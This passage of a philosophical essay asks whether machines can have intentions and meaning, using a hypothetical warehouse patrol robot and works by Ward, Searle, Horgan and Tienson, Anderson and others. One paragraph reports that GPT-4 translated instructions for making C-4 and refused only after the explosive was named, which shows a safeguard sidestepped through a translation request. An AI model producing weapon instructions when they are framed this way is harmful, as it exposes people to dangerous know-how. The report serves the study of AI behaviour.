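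Berkich also thinks Baker's idea of programming was too narrow. She treated every machine like a toy car that steers by the notches on a plastic disc, so that whoever cuts the notches determines the route. But machines can sense their surroundings, learn and even write programs. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the obstacles and compared routes themselves. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and admits that it takes further argument to show that a computer could have beliefs and desires. Baker could reply that a rover's sensors only supply more third-person information. So Berkich's case depends mainly on his claim that an intention doesn't need the thought "I".

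### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another approach defines intention by what an agent would do if it didn't have to bring the outcome about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) first gives a simple version, in which an agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

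Suppose a thief is walking towards the exit while the cleaner works at the back of the warehouse. If the robot blocks the exit, it prevents the theft but also locks the cleaner in. Preventing the theft is worth 10 to the robot, blocking the exit carries a penalty of 2, and locking the cleaner in is worth 0. Waiting carries no penalty, but the thief gets away, so it is worth 0.

| Guaranteed outcome | Value of blocking | Value of waiting | Better choice |
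|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 | Blocking |
| The robot prevents the theft | 8 | 10 | Waiting |
| The cleaner stays locked in | 8 | 0 | Blocking |

If the theft were certain to fail anyway, the robot would do better to wait than to block the exit, so it intends to prevent the theft. If the cleaner were certain to be locked in anyway, the robot would still do better to block the exit, so locking her in is only a side effect.

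The answer is different in the original example, where there is no thief and the robot mistakes the cleaner for one. Keeping her in is its way of preventing a theft. If a jammed door were certain to keep her in, waiting would be worth 10 and blocking only 8, so the robot would wait. By this test, it intends to keep her in, even though it has no general goal of confining cleaners.

An agent can have several reasons for one action. Suppose the robot also gets 5 for filming the thief's face, which it can do only from the doorway. Blocking is now worth 10 + 5 − 2 = 13. Waiting would be worth 10 if prevention were guaranteed and 5 if the film were guaranteed. Blocking is better in both cases, so by the simple test the robot intends neither outcome. But if both were guaranteed, waiting would be worth 15, more than blocking.

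Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already dealt with cases like this. They compare an action *a* with a reference set of other actions, which might contain only doing nothing. They also use expected utility, the average value of the possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. An agent intends to affect a set of variables *O*, such as whether the theft succeeds, by doing *a* if and only if there is a set *O′* that includes *O* and meets two conditions:

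1. If the variables in *O′* had the values that *a* would give them, some action in the reference set would have an expected utility at least as high as that of *a*.
2. No smaller set taken from *O′* would have this effect.

Prevention and the film together meet these conditions, so the robot intends to affect both. Adding the cleaner being locked in would violate the second condition, because prevention and the film are enough without it.

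To intend a particular result, an agent must intend to affect the relevant variable, think that its action could produce that result, and expect no other possible result to be better. A surgeon whose patient dies intended to affect whether the patient lived, but she did not intend the death because she expected survival to be better.

Ward and colleagues object to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition because the best result may be outside the agent's control. For example, a program that recommends videos may do best when the user falls asleep with the app running. By the definition, the program intends to make the user watch only in that case, which it can't influence. Ward and colleagues therefore also consider the setting, meaning the circumstances that chance determines. Suppose that fixing certain outcomes in certain settings would make some alternative policy at least as good as the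 agent's own, and that no smaller combination of outcomes and settings would do so. The agent then intentionally causes those outcomes in those settings. If the exit jams by itself one night in ten, the robot doesn't intentionally keep the thief in on that night, because he would have stayed in anyway.

Whether the robot intends an outcome can also depend on how finely we describe what happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit and kill one man. If "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" are separate variables, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, that person intends the death too. Similarly, the robot would intend the cleaner to miss her bus if a single variable covered both her being kept in and her missing the bus. Halpern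 and Kleiman-Weiner suggest combining variables when the agent can't imagine one without the other, but this doesn't help with the rule version of the robot, which can't imagine anything and has no variable for the bus.

### Testing real systems

The values 10 and 2 are part of the example, and the rule version stores nothing like them. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural definition, which doesn't require knowing an agent's values. An experimenter fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does.

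Researchers have applied a behavioural definition of intention to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A second agent, which had trained with coins in many places, changed its route when they moved the coin. By the behavioural definition, only the second agent intended to get the coin.

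Engineers could test the trained version of the patrol robot by bolting the exit from outside so that people couldn't leave. If the robot still parked in the doorway, the goal of keeping people in would not fully explain why, unless the robot couldn't see the bolt. The test assumes that the robot, like the experimenter, represents the bolt as keeping people in.

The language model GPT-4 passed some of these tests. Ward and colleagues told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana" but carried on when the user said "apple", which shows that it wasn't just reacting to the name of any fruit.

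In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives, but Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

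Testers could misread the language version of the robot in the same way. Suppose they tell it that the police have locked the exit, and it leaves the doorway. It may have left because the thief could no longer get out, or because the word "police" made it more cautious. The testers should also tell it that the police have driven past without stopping. If it still leaves, the first result is weak evidence of its intentions.

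### What passing the test shows

A programmer could add a line to the rule-based version of the robot that stops it from driving to the exit when the door is locked. The robot would then change its behaviour when something else guaranteed the outcome, as a thermostat does when sunshine warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents. The behavioural definition agrees with their other definition, which is based on the agent's own beliefs and values, only if the agent would choose the best policy under every such change and would give up an alternative only for something strictly better.

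Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a robot is committed to anything. The robot that turns back and forth between two doors could pass at every moment. While it is heading for the loading bay, bolting that door would send it elsewhere, and the same would be true of the main exit when it turns that way a second later. It always has a reason for what it is doing without having settled on anything. Ward and colleagues don't claim that passing shows commitment, since they distinguish the intention *with which* an agent acts from intentions for the future and from intentional mental states.

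Passing the test shows that a robot's action depends on an outcome in the way an intended action would. This dependence is a useful part of the structure of an intention because it separates what the robot acts to bring about from side effects. To show that the robot has an intention in Davidson's sense, we would also need reason to think that it has beliefs and desires that cause the action in the right way. An intention in Bratman's sense would also require the robot to stick to its choices.

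### The dispute over artificial agents

Some philosophers think existing machines meet important conditions for agency. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because this training is sensitive to the instrumental value of their actions. The trained version of the robot would qualify, because its training rewarded movements whose benefit came only when the guard arrived.

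In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes judging agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. All three versions of the patrol robot have some efficacy, because they can block a door without help. But Dung counts planning as a sign of agency only if the system has learned how its steps lead to its goal. The rule version does not meet this condition, because its programmers wrote the steps.

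Butlin has also argued that model-based systems act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. This argument doesn't apply to the trained version, which doesn't simulate the results of its actions. Dung thinks the argument covers too much, because it might also count the unconscious calculations that control a person's arm as acting for reasons. He suggests that a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether this ability is necessary. If it is, a sheepdog probably doesn't intend to keep the flock in, which is hard to accept.

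Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. A human guard also gets her objectives from her employer, yet she forms intentions in carrying them out. Unlike the robot, she can resign. This is a good reason to say that the robot lacks her autonomy, but not to say that it can't intend to block a door.

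Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a different argument, directed at language models. Such a system usually picks its next piece of text at random, according to probabilities the model has calculated, so the same question may get different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because the model doesn't endorse or stand by any of the answers. He concludes more broadly that such systems are not morally responsible, because responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, which in turn requires original intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.

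Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to a choice, but it doesn't rule one out either. A guard who can't decide between two doors may toss a coin and then firmly intend to cover the one it picks. Engineers can remove the randomness by having the robot always take the most probable piece of text, but that wouldn't give it intentions. What happens after the robot picks a door matters more than whether it picked at random.

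Keshet also denies that these models respond to reasons, even when they write out their reasoning first. A model may say that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. *Against Coercion* (2026), however, claims that current language models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. By its standard, an agent must be able, in at least some alternative situation, to recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. If the language version would let the cleaner out because of a fire, it might meet this standard. Keshet would call its behaviour statistical, but the fire could still be the robot's reason even if it arrived at its response statistically.

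### Commitment in the three versions

The rule version of the robot can persist in blocking the exit without being committed to keeping the cleaner in. If it stays in the alarm state until the guard resets it, it will go on blocking the exit even after she has climbed out of a window. An agent committed to keeping her in would give up when it saw her leave, or try to bring her back. The robot's programmers could add a rule about windows, but each new rule would cover only the case they had thought of.

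The trained version scores its actions again at every step and keeps no record of what it was about to do. If it drives steadily to one door, that is because driving there keeps getting the highest score. If two doors are equally good, it could turn back and forth between them. A network with a memory might learn to stick to its choice if doing so earned more reward. Berkich reports that Davidson denied that animals have beliefs, so Davidson would probably deny that even this network had intentions.

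The language version is a better candidate. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of a state to achieve, and argues that many AI systems have both. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) similarly concludes that language agents, which use a language model to write and consult records of their observations and plans, can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. Psychofunctionalism may be an exception, because language agents work so differently from people internally.

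Written records could also give the robot something like commitment. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to writing "I will block the main exit" and 0.4 to writing "I will block the loading bay", and the system randomly picks the loading bay. The model then continues from text that includes that sentence. If it keeps to that plan 95 per cent of the time, the random pick has largely settled which exit the robot will block. Engineers could test for commitment by mentioning a slightly shorter route to the main exit, which shouldn't change the plan, and by reporting that the thief has surrendered, which should end it. They could also ask the robot to recharge at the other end of the building. If it is committed to the loading bay, it should say that it can't do both.

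A robot that passed these tests would have much of what Bratman, Cohen and Levesque ask for, but passing wouldn't settle whether it could also intend the cleaner to understand its announcement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a dispute about such communicative intentions. Montemayor argued that the language model GPT-3 lacked them because it had no communicative goals and couldn't take part in a joint purpose. Attah replies that language models may have them in a weak sense, which requires only some freedom within a system of choices. That seems too weak, because even a rule-based version of the robot with two recorded announcements would have a little of this freedom. The robot would give better evidence of communicative intentions if it noticed that the cleaner hadn't understood and tried again in Polish.

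Keshet could still say that the plan is only a line of text and that the robot doesn't regard it as its own. Engineers could test how much the robot's commitment depends on that line by deleting it while the robot is on its way. If the robot then chose between the doors from scratch, its commitment would have depended entirely on the line. That alone wouldn't make the commitment fake, since a person with severe memory loss may rely on a notebook in the same way and still intend to do what she wrote. But when she reads the note, she takes it as her own plan, and Keshet thinks nothing in a language model corresponds to that.

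## Whether meaning requires consciousness or a living body

The woman with the notebook is conscious and alive, and the patrol robot may be neither, even if it plans as well as she does. There is something it is like for her to read the note and recognise the plan as her own, and her body has to keep working to stay in existence. Some philosophers think a machine without consciousness can't have original intentionality, however well it plans, talks or learns. Others think nothing can mean anything to a machine that isn't alive.

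Consciousness and a living body are separate requirements. A bacterium is alive, but few people think it is conscious. A machine that could feel pain might be conscious without being alive. Some authors require both because they think only living things, or things organised like them, can be conscious, but that is a further claim about what consciousness needs.

### The brain's causal powers

Searle claimed that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's. This claim is part of a position he called biological naturalism, according to which brain processes cause consciousness, and consciousness is itself a higher-level feature of the brain, much as digestion is a feature of the stomach. Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. In his view, a robot that ran a perfect simulation of a human guard's brain would be no closer to understanding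 its orders.

Searle's comparison with a simulated storm works only if understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a computer that simulates a clerk adding up the warehouse's stock gets the actual total. Searle's opponents think understanding is like adding, because anything that goes through the right steps is doing it. Searle also didn't say which of the brain's powers produce understanding, so engineers couldn't check the patrol robot's circuits for them.

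Schweizer argues in *Artificial Brains and Hybrid Minds* that what an experience feels like must depend on the hardware, because an abstraction can't produce anything. Seeing a red dot on a screen lasts for a measurable time, but a program considered in the abstract has no duration. Its steps take far longer on a machine made of gears than on a modern computer, and the two machines needn't have any internal physical feature in common. Even a robot that ran the program of a human mind might then have different experiences from ours. Schweizer expects its moods to differ especially, since it would have no hormones.

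A functionalist can reply that the two machines do share a causal organisation. Even if Schweizer is right, he explicitly limits his claim to felt qualities and makes none about intentionality. The alarm state might feel like nothing and still be about the cleaner. To infer that the state has no meaning because it involves no experience, we need an argument that meaning depends on experience.

### Searle's connection principle

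Searle argued in 1990 that a state can have original intentionality only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious, which he called the connection principle. He reasoned that mental states represent things under some aspects and not others. For example, a guard can suspect the person at the door without suspecting the longest-serving employee, even if they are the same person. Searle thinks that facts about neurons or behaviour never settle which aspect a state has. For a conscious thought, the aspect is part of how things seem to the thinker. On this view, if the patrol robot never has any conscious experience, its alarm state has no aspect and so isn't a mental state.

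People have beliefs that they aren't conscious of. A cleaner scrubbing a floor can believe that her bus leaves at four without thinking about it. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, explains that Searle treats such states as dispositions to produce conscious ones. On this view, the cleaner's state counts as a belief because her brain can produce the conscious thought, whereas a robot that is never conscious has no such dispositions.

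Prata objects that this conflicts with the way unconscious beliefs cause behaviour. If the cleaner scrubs faster because of the bus, without thinking about it, her belief must affect her movements while it is unconscious. But Searle says that aspects don't exist in objective phenomena such as the firing of neurons, and while the belief is unconscious her brain contains nothing else. If those neurons aren't yet about anything, it is hard to see how her belief about the bus could be what makes her hurry.

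The words "in principle" are also a problem. Searle imagined people with a blockage that stops their desire for water from ever becoming conscious. He still counted it as a desire, because the same brain state makes other people aware that they want water. Critics replied that this counts too much as mental. Many English speakers pronounce the "ng" in "singer" and "finger" differently, and they may be following a rule that none of them can bring to mind. Searle denies that such rules are mental. But another species could consciously apply the rule whenever their brains were in the same state as ours. By Searle's reasoning, we would then have a blockage. If a conscious machine with the same circuits as the patrol robot were possible, someone could even say that the robot has a blockage.

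In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore argue that Searle never found a version of the principle that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. One version rules out intentional zombies, which are creatures that have states with content but can never be conscious. Fodor and Lepore find this version plausible, but cognitive scientists can accept it because the creatures they study are conscious at least some of the time.

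A version that would conflict with cognitive science says that every unconscious state could itself have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore doubt this, using the example of a word on the tip of someone's tongue. Suppose the brain's record of the word has an activity level of 0.6, and the person would become conscious of the word at 0.7. Crossing that threshold changes what the record does, perhaps so much that the conscious state is a different state from the unconscious one.

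This doesn't help the patrol robot much. If its alarm state had content but the robot could never be conscious, the robot would be an intentional zombie, which the plausible version of the principle excludes. Their other complaint is more relevant here. They say Searle's argument for the principle is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would distinguish original intentionality from the fake kind, and they reply that he hasn't explained why relative humidity or the time of day couldn't do so. Theories based on causes or functions are at least attempts to explain what gives the alarm state its content. Anyone who rejects them in favour of experience should be able to explain what experience contributes.

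### What experience is supposed to settle

Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue for phenomenal intentionality, a kind of aboutness determined by the felt character of experience alone. Part of their case is a response to a problem that the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised in 1960. Quine imagined a foreign word, "gavagai", that people use when rabbits are around. Their behaviour fits the translation "rabbit", but it also fits "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached parts of one.

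The patrol robot's alarm state has the same problem. Whenever a person stands at the exit, so does a collection of undetached person parts. Both set off the alarm, and training that rewarded the robot for keeping one inside also rewarded it for keeping the other inside. This is harder to solve than the disjunction problem with mannequins, because no sensor can tell a person from that person's undetached parts.

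Horgan and Tienson say that conscious thoughts don't have this problem. What it is like to think that rabbits have tails is different from what it is like to think that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets. Applied to the robot, the argument is:

1. Causes, functions and behaviour leave open whether a state is about people or about undetached person parts.
2. When the cleaner consciously thinks about people, this is not left open.
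3. What it is like to think about people differs from what it is like to think about undetached person parts.
4. So what settles the content of her thought is what it is like to have it, and without experience nothing would settle it.

Horgan and Tienson argue that different wording does not fully explain why the two thoughts feel different. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about relatives who come to stay or about going to see them. The sounds are the same, but hearing it one way is a different experience from hearing it the other. People also think without words. Someone in a workshop can reach for a tool that is out of sight while continuing to talk about philosophy.

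These examples make it plausible that understanding has a felt character, but they don't show that the feeling produces the content. The cleaner's thought might feel as it does because it is about people. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object that experience and content would have to vary together in a particular way, which Horgan and Tienson haven't established. They also see reason to doubt that experience determines the content of any state outside perception. Even if the two thoughts feel different, that shows only that they are distinct thoughts. It doesn't explain why one feeling belongs to a thought about people and the other to a thought about parts.

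A functionalist may also doubt the first premise. When one person is at the exit and the language version reports "one person", the report is true if "person" refers to whole people but false if it refers to parts of people, since many parts are there. Quine's supporters can also reinterpret "one", along with any other word that would rule out the second reading. But it is much harder to show that some such reinterpretation always fits everything the robot does than to show that one fits a single alarm.

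Experience also doesn't settle which particular thing a thought is about. Horgan and Tienson imagine two beings whose experiences are always exactly alike, though one of them might be a brain in a vat. Both seem to see a crooked picture, and each experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture there. But they accept that the conditions for accuracy differ in another sense, because two people with this experience may be looking at different pictures. If the cleaner had a duplicate in another city, the two women would feel the same worry about different buses. The 2019 article *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* objects that Horgan and Tienson aren't clear enough about which kind of content experience is supposed to determine. The guard who gets the robot's call needs to know whether the alarm is about the woman at the exit, and a feeling alone couldn't make the alarm about her.

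Horgan and Tienson claim that experience is enough for one kind of intentionality, phenomenal intentionality, which is pervasive in human life. This leaves room for other kinds, so it does not follow that the robot's states have no content. Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, discusses Brian Loar's claim that phenomenal intentionality is more fundamental than the ordinary kind that depends on a thinker's surroundings. Kriegel (2013) describes a still stronger view, which he attributes to Brentano, that phenomenal intentionality is the only kind.

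The strongest view would exclude a robot without experience, but it brings back the problem of unconscious beliefs. It implies that the cleaner's belief about the bus had no content of its own while she was scrubbing. A supporter could reply that the belief gets its content from the conscious thoughts it can produce, and that the robot has no such thoughts. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that only experience can make content determinate, which the rabbit example doesn't establish.

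### Robby and Sally

Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what we owe to a thing. He imagines that in 2050 a man called John has spent his family's fortune on Robby, a robot that mines a medicinal compound on a distant planet. Twenty-five of John's relatives depend on the income. Robby meets the conditions that functional theories set for having beliefs, but it isn't conscious.

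When the price of C1 collapses, John sends Robby to a second planet, which is rich in an industrial solvent, C2. Conditions there distort Robby's sensors, but by luck its C1 detector now responds to C2. Robby announces 4 kilograms of C1 between 0.5 and 0.75 metres down only when there are 40 pounds of C2 between 50 and 75 feet down.

John corrects this with two cheap translation modules. The first, between Robby's language centre and its voice, changes "C1" to "C2" and adjusts the quantities. The second, behind the microphones, reverses these changes. Robby's central system still produces a sentence about wanting to extract C1 to provide the world with a medicine. Everyone else hears that Robby wants to extract C2 to provide a solvent, but the sentence that returns to the central system is about C1 again.

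What Robby wants now seems to depend on whether the modules are part of it. If they are, Robby wants C2 and says so, but if they are external devices that John has attached, Robby wants C1 and the modules misreport this. Anderson calls this the composition problem and argues that functional theories can solve it only by drawing an arbitrary boundary around the system. The warehouse owner could create the same problem by fitting the language version of the patrol robot with modules that swap "intruder" and "visitor".

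In a second story, Anderson imagines kidnapping his neighbour Sally and taking her to an alien planet. Her senses malfunction there, so she seems to be at home raising flowers, her favourite activity. In fact she is mining C2 for him, and two modules hidden in her brain translate what she says and hears. If the modules were parts of Sally, she would really want to mine C2, and her kidnapper could claim to have repaired her. Anderson finds this absurd and morally offensive. If she discovered the truth after 50 years and screamed that she had thought she was raising plants, her word "plants" would mean plants, and her statement would be true.

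Anderson concludes that the conscious states that make Sally matter morally also determine what her thoughts are about and show that the modules aren't part of her. Robby has nothing that could do this. So only a moral patient, a being that deserves moral concern, can have beliefs. This includes dogs but not thermostats. On this view, we have to find out whether the patrol robot deserves moral concern before we can say whether it believes that someone is at the door. Anderson allows that moral status might have a source other than consciousness, but he can't conceive of one.

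His main target is a theory on which a state's content is the information it carries, and the state is a belief if it functions as one in the system. A defender of functional accounts can also ask what the modules are for. Sally learned to recognise plants long before the kidnapping, and her desire to raise them developed with that ability. The modules serve the kidnapper's purpose by preventing her from discovering that she isn't raising any plants. Since this defeats her own purpose, there is good reason to treat the modules as his equipment. This gives the right answer about Sally without mentioning consciousness.

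Sally's 50 years on the planet are harder to explain. Many philosophers think that if someone moves to a place where a different liquid fills the lakes, her word "water" will eventually refer to the new liquid. Anderson objects that nobody can say how long this takes, and that Sally's kidnapper would become innocent on the day the reference changed. A defender of functions can reply that Sally's mining habits persist because they seem to her to produce flowers, so they don't acquire the function of getting C2 merely by continuing.

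If we appeal to purposes, the answer about Robby is less definite. John built the detector to find C1 and then kept using it because it finds C2, as a franchise holder in Panama might use Dennett's American vending machine. The state that guides the drill would therefore come to be about C2, wherever we draw Robby's boundary. But the sentence about a medicine is left over from the first design, and perhaps nothing settles whether Robby wants C1 or C2. Dennett would accept that, but he needn't say the same about Sally, because her past clearly favours flowers.

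Anderson also seems to have the order of explanation wrong. The kidnapper wronged Sally partly by frustrating her desire to raise flowers, but we can't recognise that wrong unless we already know that she wanted flowers and not C2. Anderson could reply that her experience settles what she wanted and also gives her moral status. But then experience alone explains what she wanted, and his theory faces the objections to phenomenal intentionality.

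Anderson adds that even if Robby had genuine intentions, John would have little reason to respect them while his 25 relatives were facing homelessness. If Robby feels nothing, we would treat it more like a thermostat than a person. Anderson may be right about how much Robby's intentions would matter morally, but this doesn't show that Robby couldn't have them.

### Having something at stake

The argument that meaning requires life starts from the idea that nothing matters to a machine. *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* (Dennett, 1994) attributes to Haugeland the claim that nothing could properly matter to an artificial intelligence, and that mattering is crucial to consciousness. Haugeland made this claim about traditional AI programs, not robots.

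Bishop and Nasuto (2026) make a similar claim about robots in *From Maps to Metabolism*. In 2011 they had already criticised what they call tin-can robotics, in which engineers make a robot's parts and join them together. They were criticising the hope that enough sensors and sufficiently complex behaviour would give such a robot understanding. A living cell, by contrast, keeps making the molecules it consists of, a process the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called autopoiesis, or self-making.

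On this view, an animal's hunger is more than a signal that leads to eating. It matters to the animal because its body will break down without food. Bishop and Nasuto note that Evan Thompson discussed this position at length in his 2007 book *Mind in Life*. They say the robot's goals are only values that somebody else has assigned to it.

Bishop and Nasuto use a theory by Mark Bickhard to connect this with meaning. Like a flame, a living thing lasts only while energy and material keep flowing through it. Bickhard holds that a representation is correct if acting on it helps keep the system going, and incorrect if it doesn't. This would explain how a state could be wrong without anyone judging it, as when Harnad's castaway eats a poisonous mushroom.

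But a false belief can help its holder survive. Suppose the cleaner avoids aisle six because she wrongly believes it is haunted, and so escapes a gas leak. Bickhard's supporters could say that the standard applies to what such beliefs usually do, or to what they did in the past. They would then be appealing to something like Millikan's functions, and the trained version of the robot may have such functions without being alive.

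Bishop and Nasuto don't think living tissue is enough for understanding either. They describe an experiment in which Nasuto and colleagues connected cultured rat neurons to a mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors. The system showed no evidence of understanding or independent agency. Bishop and Nasuto think this is because the neurons lacked the metabolic, hormonal and bodily surroundings they have in an animal. But the culture also lacked the organisation of a rat's brain, so a functionalist would have expected the same result.

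### A patrol robot that looks after itself

Suppose engineers make the trained version responsible for its own upkeep. When its battery falls below 20 per cent, it leaves its patrol and drives to a charging dock. It backs away from forklifts and learns to avoid a ramp that jolts its wheels.

In 1994 Dennett discussed Cog, a humanoid robot that he was helping a team at MIT to build. Its elbows had exposed motors under a touch-sensitive skin, and the team hoped that it would quickly learn not to bump them. Dennett argued that the reasons for saying that something mattered to Cog would exactly parallel our reasons for saying so of animals. If Cog's pleasures and pains seemed crude, people might say the same about a clam's. He thought that this put most of the burden of proof on the sceptics.

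The parallel concerns what such a robot does, so how strong it is depends on whether behaviour is good evidence of caring. What a robot says is weaker evidence. The version that uses language might say it was afraid of losing power, but in a comment reported by Bishop and Nasuto, the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that fluent language is no longer a reliable sign of experience in AI systems.

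Even if recharging mattered to the patrol robot, this would not explain why its alarm state is about intruders. The robot needs the dock, but the alarm would affect its survival only if, for example, thieves sometimes took robots apart for their batteries. Someone who thinks meaning requires life could reply that once something matters to a system, its other states can have content too. The cleaner can see that a door is green without caring about the colour. But then we would still need causes or functions, rather than mattering, to explain why one state is about a door and another is about an intruder.

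One difference between metabolism and this kind of self-maintenance is that a living body makes its own parts, whereas the patrol robot only charges a body that a factory made. Engineers could reduce this difference by letting the robot print and fit new wheels, and then new parts for the printer. But it is hard to see how making its own wheels would help the robot represent intruders.

A living body also can't safely stop, whereas a robot with a flat battery can stand in a cupboard for a year and start again with the same settings. Engineers could change this by storing the settings in memory that is erased when the power fails, so that running out of charge would destroy everything the robot had learned. If this kind of risk gave states their content, engineers could give the alarm state a meaning by fitting a worse memory chip. And if doctors could freeze the cleaner and revive her unharmed,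 her worry about the bus would still have been about the bus.

Bishop and Nasuto would say that these changes leave out what is special about life, that the activity of the whole produces and maintains every component. They cite mathematical work by Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie, which they take to prove that a system either has this closure completely or lacks it, so nobody could achieve it by adding parts one at a time. If the proof is sound, it helps explain how living things differ from machines, but not why a system would need this closure for its states to be about a cleaner.

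A functionalist will say that the important feature of hunger is its role in directing an animal's attention, changing what the animal learns and competing with its other needs. A robot could have a state that played the same role without making its own molecules. Dennett allows that organic materials might be necessary in practice, because nothing else may be as fast and compact, but he denies that they have a special power no other material could reproduce.

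Bishop and Nasuto answer that two systems could share a pattern of causes and effects even if only one of them had anything at stake. They add that "the right organisation" is an abstract type, and that an observer has to decide which systems belong to it. But metabolism is also a type of organisation, shared by bacteria and mice. If sorting systems into types makes computation depend on an observer, it should make metabolism depend on one too. They say that each case of consciousness is identical to a particular physical process, but they still have to explain what distinguishes those processes from others. They can't simply say that the processes are biological, since they accept that an artificial system could in principle be conscious.

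Part of the disagreement comes from the word "matter". Water matters to a tomato plant in the sense that its metabolism needs water to keep it alive, but few people would conclude that the plant has beliefs about water. Catching the bus matters to the cleaner in another sense, because she cares about it. If caring requires feeling, the demand for life becomes a demand for consciousness. A robot that dreaded a flat battery would then meet the demand without a metabolism, unless Bishop and Nasuto are right that feeling requires a metabolism or something equivalent. If caring requires only that a need guides what a system notices, learns and chooses, better engineering might be enough to make a robot care.

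## What tests and surveys can show

Engineers have repeatedly built machines that do what people had thought only a mind could do, yet philosophers still disagree about whether machines have minds. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that the only reliable sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied situations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of why people see human qualities in machines, points out that until recently machines generally couldn't hold such varied conversations. The language version of the patrol robot would come much closer to meeting Descartes's standard, but this wouldn't persuade Searle or anyone else who thinks understanding requires consciousness.

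There were good reasons to distrust conversation as a test of understanding long before today's language models, so people who reject it now aren't necessarily changing their standards. In the 1960s, people who typed messages to ELIZA, a simple chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy because of superficial features of its replies. Cappelen and Dever say that this impression soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts with today's language models. The review replies that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. We would expect the impression to last if the patrol robot understood its orders, but also if its makers had simply become better at producing that impression.

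### A security robot that states its intentions

Some experiments have used robots with much the same job as the patrol robot. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Lyons and colleagues showed 320 people a video of a robot checking three visitors' credentials. The robot let visitors in if it could verify their credentials and otherwise told them to go back to the security checkpoint. It also used a non-lethal device on one visitor, who was working with the researchers. The researchers varied how reliable the robot was and what participants learned about its social intent, and each participant saw one of the eight combinations.

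*Human–Autonomy Teaming* found that a robot's reliability affected both how much people trusted it and how trustworthy they thought it was. Its stated intent also affected how trustworthy they thought it was, and they rated its benevolence and integrity higher when that intent involved self-sacrifice. A follow-up with 340 people, *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent as Predictors* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024), found that people trusted a robot described as benevolent more than one described as self-protective. The stated intent seemed to matter most when the robot could decide whether to act on it.

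These results don't show that the participants thought the robot had intentions. *Trusting Robocop*, a related study, adapted a questionnaire about trust between people by replacing the person with a robot. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "The robot is very concerned about others' welfare." Someone who agreed might have meant only that the makers had built the robot to avoid hurting people. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* reports the similar view that people who call an automated system benevolent are really judging its designer.

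Suppose the warehouse owner states on a label that the rule version will risk damage to itself rather than hurt anyone. If the label is accurate, the cleaner has good reason to trust the robot more, as she might trust a lift more after reading its safety certificate. But her trust is weak evidence about whether the robot intends to protect her.

### What people say robots can feel and know

Studies that ask people directly which mental states robots have reached different results. *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) summarises several. Gray, Gray and Wegner found in 2007 that people credited robots with states such as memory and planning but not with fear, pain or pleasure. In 2010, Sytsma and Machery found that people were reluctant to say that a robot felt pain or anger but more willing to say that it saw red or smelled a banana. Buckwalter and Phelan found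 that people's answers changed with the function the robot was described as having.

Fiala and colleagues let participants say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it "identified" the box's location. Participants preferred descriptions that didn't attribute a mental state. So when people in other studies agree that a robot knows something, they may do so partly because they weren't given a better word to choose.

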